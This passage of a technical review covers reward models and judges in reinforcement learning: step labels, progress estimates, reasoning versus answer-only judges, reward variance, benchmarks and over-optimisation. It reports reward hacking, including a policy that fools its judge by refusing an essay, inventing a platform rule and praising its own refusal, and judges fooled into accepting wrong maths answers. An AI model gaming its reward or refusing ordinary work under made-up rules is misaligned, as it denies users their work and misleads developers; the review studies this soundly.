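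The training labels come from rollouts, with 32 to 128 continuations of each partial solution and more for harder problems. A step gets the label "Yes" if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A step that lowers the rate from 50% to 45% passes, because the ratio is 0.9, but one that lowers it from 50% to 30% fails. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 worked worse, probably because sampling noise then causes many harmless steps to fail.

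The written reasoning comes from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which produces an analysis and a program for every step. Zhao and colleagues keep a solution only if a language model's judgement of each step agrees with the rollout label. This discards about 51% of the candidates and leaves 23,000 training examples. The filter removes many cases where a wrong step leads to the right answer or where the continuing model fails after a correct step, but it can't remove explanations that reach the right label for the wrong reason.

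ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, and its F1 score combines performance on flawed and correct solutions. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 75.2, compared with 60.0 for a judge trained on the same data without reasoning. Combining eight judgements raised its score to 80.5, above the 78.3 of a 72-billion-parameter model that outputs a number directly. A version without the programs scored 78.8, so most of the improvement came from the written analysis. The judge's teacher, QwQ-32B, scored 83.7, so the smaller model had learned much but not all of its teacher's skill.

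GenPRM judges whether a step seriously lowers the success rate, not how much progress the step makes. A step that only restates the problem leaves the success rate unchanged, so it gets the passing label "Yes".

### Agents that revise their own estimates

Most agent tasks lack a short program that can check each step. RePro, a method from Ma and colleagues, instead has the agent revise its own progress estimates once it knows how the attempt ended.

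The first test used prompts alone on WebShop. Asking DeepSeek for a progress estimate before each action lowered its success rate from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent treated a colour as already selected when it was only available, and put its progress at 80%. Showing the models past attempts with progress estimates made in hindsight raised success to 59.6% for DeepSeek and 47.3% for GPT-5.1. The same attempts with random progress numbers gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so the estimates added about 2 points.

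The agent first learns to imitate reviews that DeepSeek-V4 writes of successful attempts. It then reviews its own attempts. If $p_t$ is its revised estimate before action $t$, the action earns $\beta(p_{t+1}-p_t)$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the reward. The agent also earns a reward when its original estimates agree with its revised ones.

The hindsight reward seems to help beyond the imitation stage. On WebShop, agents that imitated the reviews but then trained without the progress rewards reached 75.0%, 78.9% and 79.7% at three model sizes, while agents trained with the full method reached 81.6%, 83.6% and 84.4%. These are the best results from each run, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

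However, the same model produces both sets of estimates, so they can agree and still be wrong. The imitation data also contain only successful attempts, so the agent is trained on no examples of how to review a failure, where it is hardest to decide which steps still made progress.

### Robot judges that write out the remaining steps

The judge in *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first lists the actions a robot still has to take and then outputs a progress score. For the cup task, it might write "lift the cup, move it to the shelf, release it". To produce the training text, a large vision-language model is given each complete recording, divides it into subtasks, and describes what remains to be done at individual moments. The resulting dataset covers about 400,000 attempts and 60 million frames. The final stage of training uses about 15,000 attempts, selected because their subtasks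 closely matched the video.

The progress labels come from the same subtasks. Each subtask starts with an equal share of the total, adjusted for its duration by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Within a subtask, progress rises in proportion to how much the image changes from frame to frame. The label therefore barely rises while a robot pauses, which improves on labels based on elapsed time. But the label can never fall, because the formula only adds amounts that are zero or positive. A falling cup changes the image as much as a rising one, so the label goes up in both cases.

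An ablation suggests that writing out the remaining steps helps a little. Feng and colleagues adapted the model to new tasks with one successful demonstration of each, then measured how well it told success from failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It scored 0.79 with the written steps and 0.76 without them. When they skipped the large-scale training on subtasks, writing out the steps lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.59. BTPO's developers similarly found that reasoning from an untrained judge didn't help.

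### Checking events before scoring

*ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses no training data for the judge. It runs a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, as two agents. The first watches a recorded attempt and proposes a timeline of events, such as "the gripper closes on the cup". It can zoom in on part of the image or replay a short interval more slowly. The second agent must look at the video again before it confirms or corrects each event. It then draws the progress curve, which falls after each setback and gives no credit for failed grasps.

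The written reasoning has no reference answers. Instead, ordinary software checks that the agents have viewed the relevant frames, including those just before and after an event. Editing an event cancels its confirmation. These rules ensure that the judge has viewed the frames, but not that it has interpreted them correctly. The system also works only on recordings, because it may need later frames to tell whether a grasp succeeded.

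To test the system, Hu and colleagues made 500 simulated videos of a robot arm moving one of two objects. They paired each video with the correct instruction and with an instruction to move the other object. The score should never rise when the video is paired with the wrong instruction.

| System | Correlation with time, correct instruction | Share of time without false progress, wrong instruction |
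|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.98 | 24% |
| TOPReward, larger model | 0.95 | 38% |
| ARS | 0.995 | 92% |
| ARS correcting Robometer's scores | 0.99 | 92% |

Robometer's scores rose smoothly and in the right order when the instruction was correct, but they also rose for most of the time that the robot was moving the wrong object. CriticHack exploited the same weakness with the wrong drawer. ARS corrected most of these errors even when it started from Robometer's scores.

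On a set of long simulated tasks, Hu and colleagues used the scores to select which recorded actions a policy should imitate. The success rate was 13.7 percentage points higher than when the policy imitated all the recorded actions, and 10.3 points higher than with the best competing reward model.

### The shortage of partial comparisons

None of these four step judges was trained on human comparisons of partial attempts, which are scarce. Preference datasets mostly contain finished responses. Feng and colleagues note that robot datasets rarely even mark where one subtask ends and the next begins. Wu and colleagues did compare failed attempts, but a language model chose between them.

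IRPM's training method could in principle use partial attempts. The judge would rate two unfinished attempts several times each and receive a reward when its ratings placed the more advanced attempt above the other. Event2Reward's annotations supply some suitable pairs, such as the moments before and after a drop. Pairs from different attempts are harder to label, because someone has to decide which of two incomplete routes is closer to success. Training on either kind of pair would teach the judge which state is further along, but not how much further along it is.

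Such pairs would be most useful when a judge has the wrong list of steps. Suppose the shelf is inside a closed cupboard, and the judge's list for a one-armed robot is "grasp the cup, carry it to the shelf, release it". The judge's score rises smoothly while the robot carries the cup to a door it has no free hand to open. The score matches the written steps and correlates well with time, so neither check reveals the mistake. Comparing this attempt with one that has only opened the door would reveal it, because the judge would rank the second attempt lower and a person would rank it higher.

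## Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Researchers usually rate a judge by its static accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with reference labels on a fixed test set. In training, however, the judge scores a policy that keeps changing in response to those scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) called it an open question whether static accuracy predicts how well training will go. Several groups have since trained policies with different judges to find out.

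### An experiment with creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, released in October 2026, compares reasoning judges with answer-only judges, which give a verdict immediately. Both read two stories written for the same prompt and pick the better one.

The researchers used a reference judge, rather than people, to judge the policies' stories. They trained this answer-only judge, which has 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. It then labelled about 22,000 further pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reasoning and answer-only judges at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size.

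The researchers then used these judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the update makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. If the two verdicts conflict, training skips the pair. The main runs lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled stories from the policy, and they used the reference judge's comparisons of these stories to compute an Elo rating for each version of the policy.

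| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. A lead of 135 points means the reference judge would prefer the leading policy's story about 69% of the time. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but they reflect only the uncertainty in the stored comparisons. Each setting had one training run with each kind of judge, so the variation between runs is unknown.

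In the runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy trained with the reasoning judge hacked its reward, by the reference judge's standard. Its rating from the reference judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from the judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a peak reference rating of 961.

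The researchers also used untrained judges of this size. Policies trained with them peaked at 542 with reasoning and 476 without, so training the judge raised the peak in both cases. At step 460, the policy with the untrained reasoning judge led the one with the trained reasoning judge 542 to 501, but ten steps earlier it trailed 414 to 577, so the ratings are too noisy for this final reversal to mean much. Across all eight settings, policies with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, and those with answer-only judges lost 60.

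Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even beyond the size of the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. (These ratings come from a larger pool of competitors and aren't comparable with those in the previous two paragraphs.) The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges. Their peak rating was 1,507 at 8 billion parameters but 1,451 at 14 billion, slightly below that of the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked sooner than the 4-billion-parameter one, at about step 130 rather than step 320.

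A separate test used the same reasoning judge at different points in its training. The judge's static accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. This is the cleaner evidence that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy, because the two versions had the same size, format and training objective, but it is still only one comparison by one reference judge.

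### How much depends on the reference judge?

The answer-only judges learned to imitate the reference judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts. The difference in their results could therefore come from the training objective, the format or both.

The reference judge may also favour policies trained by judges like itself. All the models come from the Qwen3 family, and the reference judge is answer-only, as are the more successful judges. The researchers suggest that judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when they read unfamiliar stories. Answer-only judges would then agree with the reference for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers did not test this explanation.

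A small follow-up with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was inconclusive. It compared the best stories from two settings and chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges, the answer-only policy won 17 of 40. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In the same 4-billion-parameter setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line.

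In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking with a reference judge that reasons, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually scored well with that judge but badly with the reference. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both.

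A judge's static agreement with the reference did not predict whether policies trained with that judge would score well with the reference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, but only the smaller judge's policies scored well with the reference. Giving the larger judge rubrics written by the reference raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent reward hacking.

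But the policy earned its high scores with bad answers. When a user asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, a Llama policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 examples they inspected. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares responses on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5.

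The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because in both, the judges that did best were the ones that judged most like the reference. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning. When they skipped this stage and used reinforcement learning alone, as in the creative writing experiment, reasoning judges led to the same reward hacking as non-reasoning ones. At 4 billion parameters, skipping the stage lowered static agreement by less than one point, from 85.9 to 85.1. Neither result shows which kind of judge would lead to writing that people consider better.

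### Why accuracy isn't enough

Accuracy counts how many pairs a judge ranks correctly, but not which pairs it gets wrong or how far apart it puts the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the distance between scores can determine how fast a policy learns. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model $r$ gives to the responses a policy $\pi$ would write for a prompt $x$. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses:

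$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, there is almost nothing to reinforce and the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also prove that the gradient can't recover quickly, because its rate of change is small too. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

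For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, and two judges score them:

| Response | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.520 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.505 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.495 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.480 | 0.1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | – | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.0002 | 0.085 |

Judge A may score gibberish 0 and brilliant answers 1, but this policy writes neither. If the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, basic policy-gradient training changes that number in proportion to the response's probability times its score minus the average score. For response 1, this product is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 with judge A and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 with judge B. Judge B moves the logits for responses 2 and 3 in the wrong direction, but only by 0.025 each. Overall, the policy's average true quality initially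 rises about 18 times as fast with judge B as with judge A.

Group-relative training changes the comparison because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. The four advantages become 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37 with judge A, and the middle two swap with judge B. Judge A now trains the policy better, by about 13%. The theorem covers training without this division, so it applies less directly to GRPO.

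Dividing by the spread helps only if the small differences are real. Suppose judge A is a generative judge whose score for the same response varies with its reasoning, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging many scores per response still gives a perfect ranking, but a single score per response puts response 1 above response 4 only 71% of the time. GRPO would then magnify the errors along with the signal. With the same noise, judge B would almost never rank those two responses in the wrong order.

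### The best reward model depends on the policy

Judge A would work well for a weaker policy that writes gibberish half the time, because the scores would be split between about 0 and about 0.5, with a variance of roughly 0.06. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that there are pairs of reward models and sets of starting policies where each reward model trains a different set well and the other set arbitrarily slowly.

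They tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models was the true reward with its scores squeezed together, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on models that ranked about two-thirds of the policy's responses correctly and had variances above 0.5. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of these less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

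After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, and a simple average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but this is partly an artefact of testing so few models and including the squeezed one. High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance for every policy raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much. Which of the four models worked best depended on the policy.

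Low variance can't directly explain the creative writing results, because online DPO uses only the judge's verdict and ignores the size of the score gap. The judge influences the update through which pairs it gets wrong and which it drops because its verdicts conflict. Two judges that make the same number of mistakes can therefore push the policy in different directions.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse which scoring errors affect the policy's training. A wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response. How far a bad response scores below the policy's average usually doesn't matter either. Some errors even help, because scoring a common mediocre response too low can stop it from attracting probability that would otherwise go to a rare excellent one.

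Suppose a policy writes a half-right answer 50% of the time, a fully right one 1% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. With rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.26. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, the half-right answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the fully right answer's at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. The policy therefore moves mostly towards half-right answers, and they prove that it can stay near them for an arbitrarily long time. If the half-right answer gets 0 instead, its logit falls and only the fully right answer's logit grows.

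Partial credit is useful when every attempt fails, but it can slow learning when the policy already succeeds occasionally and produces partial successes far more often. Shang and colleagues also created versions of the usual accuracy measure that count harmful errors more heavily. These versions typically predicted training results better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

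### Do benchmarks predict training results?

Benchmarks predict how well a reward model does at best-of-$N$ selection, where it picks one of several finished responses, much better than they predict reinforcement learning results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can find the one correct response among four. Across 113 reward models, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses. A strong correlation makes sense because selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

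Malik and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. They therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model, instead of using the published reward model as it is.

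Researchers have also compared several other benchmarks with results from later use. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, found a positive correlation with best-of-$N$ results but did not test reinforcement learning. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced PPE, the benchmark on which J1 was tested. They compared 12 measures in 12 domains with how people voted on the trained models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests judgements tailored to individual users and reports a higher correlation with the results of both selection and reinforcement learning than other benchmarks.

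How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance can depend heavily on what the benchmark covers. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models using GRPO. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

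A judge's reasons may be a better guide than its verdicts to how well it trains a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the specialised 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* with an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two models' accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with the Qwen3 model kept improving, while one trained with the specialised judge collapsed. On one benchmark, the specialised judge's reasons didn't match the reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the Qwen3 model.

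They then trained their own judges. Rewarding correct verdicts raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6 on a set of standard tests, slightly below the 58.1 achieved with the untrained judge. Also requiring the judge's reasons to match a reference explanation gave a similar accuracy of 89.8% and a better policy, which averaged 59.7. Across all their judges, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's performance, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of verdicts that were right for matching reasons. That share is a promising measure, but the correlations come from about seven judges, and one policy's collapse could account for much of the pattern. In addition, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them.

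### What a useful test would include

Developers should test a judge on responses from the policy it will train. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the learned reward model that was most accurate on other models' responses (76%) was the least accurate on the policy's own (59%). Most public benchmarks can't test a judge on the policy's own responses, because they use the same fixed set for everyone. The policy's responses also change during training, so developers need to repeat the test as training continues, whether or not they revise the judge.

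The test should also measure how far apart the judge scores those responses, and compare the gaps with how much its scores vary when it judges the same response again. RewardBench 2 includes a related check, although its answers don't come from the policy. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model does well if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

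Random pairs contain few of the mistakes that training is likely to exploit. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead selects the pairs on which two reward models disagree most and asks Claude Sonnet 4 which response is better. The model that led the original RewardBench 2 ranking came last of ten in this test. The method finds errors that only one of the two models makes, but it misses errors they share and relies on Claude's judgement. Developers can also label a few hundred of the policy's own attempts and check whether any kind of failure scores above average, as *CriticHack* showed for robots.

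None of these checks replaces training a policy and having people read what it writes. Using a different judge model isn't enough, since the invented platform rules fooled GPT-4.1 as well as the reference. A short trial run isn't enough either, because Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply. The full 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs.

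## In what ways can a reward change during training, and what does each do to learning?

A policy's average reward can rise or fall during training because the policy has changed, because the reward has changed, or because the people whose preferences it represents have changed. Five situations are easy to confuse:

| Situation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward meets new responses | Only the policy | A frozen judge reads a kind of essay that was absent from its training data |
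| A policy-indexed reward | The policy, and the reward with it | The reward for a step is how much it raises the current policy's chance of success |
| A planned schedule | The reward, at points the developers chose | The policy trains against one reward model, then another |
| Revision after failures | The reward, in reply to the policy's behaviour | Developers penalise padding once the policy starts to pad |
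| Changing preferences | The people | A user comes to enjoy content they once asked not to see |

### A fixed reward and new responses

A frozen reward model keeps the same parameters throughout training, but the responses it scores change. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are too high. True quality then rises more slowly than the score and may eventually fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

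Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurement. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the initial one, the gold scores followed

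$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them for longer.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why true quality can lag behind the proxy's score. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. They attribute the reversal, where true quality does fall, mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If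 longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

They found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

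where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They derive this from a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more units (nats) of divergence.

The experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

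True quality doesn't have to rise before it falls. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems with GRPO. The only reward came from frozen judges that saw each solution without the correct answer. These are three of the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 steps:

| Judge | Test answers the judge accepted | Test answers that were correct |
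|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Average test accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points with any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges accepted some wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common. In one such answer, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

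A control run that based the reward on the correct answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned more from a better reward. The control produced no clear gain for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The judge's rewards therefore account for the collapse to 2%, but not for the smaller policy's failure to improve.

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones before training were generally fooled less by the end. Size alone was a poor predictor of this, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely.

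### A reward that moves with the policy

Suppose a step in a maths solution is to write the problem as an equation, and its reward is its step advantage, the amount it raises the policy's chance of a correct answer. For an early policy, the step raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.6, so the reward is 0.30. A later policy usually succeeds with or without the step, which raises its chance only from 0.95 to 0.97. The reward has fallen to 0.02, although nobody edited the reward function and the step is just as sound.

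The smaller reward correctly measures how much the step helps the later policy, but it is much harder to estimate. To measure the gain with a standard error half its size, developers need about 20 continuations from each side of the step for the early policy and about 770 for the later one. If the estimates stay equally noisy throughout training, the noise eventually exceeds the gain.

A step's advantage can also grow or change sign during training. A substitution might be useless to an early policy that can't finish the resulting algebra but valuable to a later one that can. Writing out every small calculation might help the early policy but only use up the later one's word limit.

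This kind of reward goes out of date if the reward model is frozen. A model trained on the early policy's results would still give the step about 0.30, which is the advantage under the old policy. An advantage measured under a different policy can still be a useful reward, and Setlur and colleagues deliberately used a separate prover for this, but it no longer describes the policy in training. Some reward models also depend on the policy for their inputs. Failure monitors that read a policy's internal features, for example, have to be refitted for each policy, as Liang and colleagues note in their survey of robot reward models.

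### When a moving potential is safe

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged when the potential is fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this also holds for a potential that changes during training, provided that the shaping reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

where $t$ is the time at which the policy arrived in state $s$, and $t'$ the time at which it arrived in the next state $s'$. The condition is that the potential subtracted on leaving a state must be the one added on entering it. The intermediate potentials then still cancel, and the total over an attempt changes only by $-\Phi(s_0,t_0)$, the potential of the starting state. As before, a task that ends needs a final potential of zero.

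The theorem shows that a policy can converge even if the potential never stops changing. Some researchers had believed that the potential had to converge first. A developer can therefore use the current policy's estimated value as a potential, and the fall from 0.30 to 0.02 doesn't change which policy is best.

The guarantee fails if the training code looks up the potential again on leaving. Suppose an attempt starts and ends at a potential of zero and passes through one state in between. The reward model scores that state 0.4 on entry, receives an update, and scores it 0.6 on leaving. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are

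$$(0.4 - 0) + (0 - 0.6) = -0.2$$

The sum no longer telescopes, and the residue of −0.2 acts as a penalty for visiting the state. If the revisions were random, the residues would average out and only add noise. But estimated chances of success tend to rise as a policy improves, so the residues would be mostly negative, and largest for the states whose estimates had risen most. Developers can avoid these residues by storing the entry score or by using one version of the reward model for the whole attempt.

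The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. A fixed potential has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko show that this isn't true of a potential that changes during training, because it keeps influencing what the policy explores.

### Planned schedules

In a planned schedule, the reward stays fixed within each stage and changes at a known point. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models for chemistry. One copy of a model might describe a molecule in words, while a frozen copy reads the description. The reward is the average log-probability that the frozen copy assigns to the original molecule, plus a bonus for valid formatting. In the next stage, the copies swap tasks, so the improved describer scores attempts to produce molecules from descriptions.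 Kong and colleagues freeze the scoring copy partly to keep the reward stable. If both copies learned at once, they could also drift towards descriptions that only they can decode.

A schedule can also make a difficult reward easier to learn. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to each of several simulated users who wanted a walking robot to move in different ways. Some of these models, however accurate, gave the initial policy little to learn from. At each stage, the method picks the worst-served user among those whom at least one saved policy already serves reasonably well. It then trains on that user's reward, starting from the saved policy that suits them best and penalizing drift from that policy.

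The developers fix the reward models in advance, but their order depends on test runs of the saved policies. A policy trained for a new user may work less well for an earlier user, so the method keeps every saved policy and, at the end, gives each user the one their own reward model scores highest. With 12 users, average satisfaction was 1.3 to 1.9 times that of the best competing method across four simulated tasks.

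A learner can follow only a limited amount of total change in its reward. *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (Bohne, Petrulionyte et al., 2026) studies a broader class of problems with drifting objectives, and its guarantee requires the total drift to grow more slowly than the number of training rounds. A reward that keeps changing by 0.1 every round breaks this condition, while one whose changes steadily shrink towards zero meets it. The paper's method averages updates from recent rounds to reduce noise, but a longer average also includes more updates for outdated objectives.

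### Rewards revised after failures

Suppose a judge gives higher scores to long answers, the policy learns to pad them, and the developers add a penalty for padding. The same policy's average score might fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and training would then discourage responses it had previously reinforced. Unlike a planned change, this one depends on what the policy did, because the developers revise the judge to correct the last set of mistakes. Liu and colleagues made one such revision, adding a rule and formatting safeguards to the reference judge's prompt after early policies produced answers designed to win high scores. Later policies still won undeserved high scores by inventing platform rules.

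Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\,\log k$$

A second round adds $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, a third adds $0.41\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$. The prediction assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

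*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a larger reward model providing the gold score in place of human annotators. Each round collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at large distances, although the gains had levelled off after the third. The match with the formula is only qualitative, because the most reliable version restarted the policy from its original state each round instead of continuing from the previous one.

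Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy also mattered, because a better reward model didn't reliably repair a damaged policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become less varied, so the new reward model had less to select from.

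### What group-relative training absorbs

GRPO subtracts the group's average score and usually divides by the spread, so some changes to a reward have no effect on the update. Suppose four responses to one prompt, A to D, score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then the reward changes:

| Change to the reward | New scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
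| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| The gaps change but the order doesn't | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, 1.67 |
| C and D swap places | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | −1.34, −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 |
| Every score rises by 0.5, but C and D keep their old scores | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.45, 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 |

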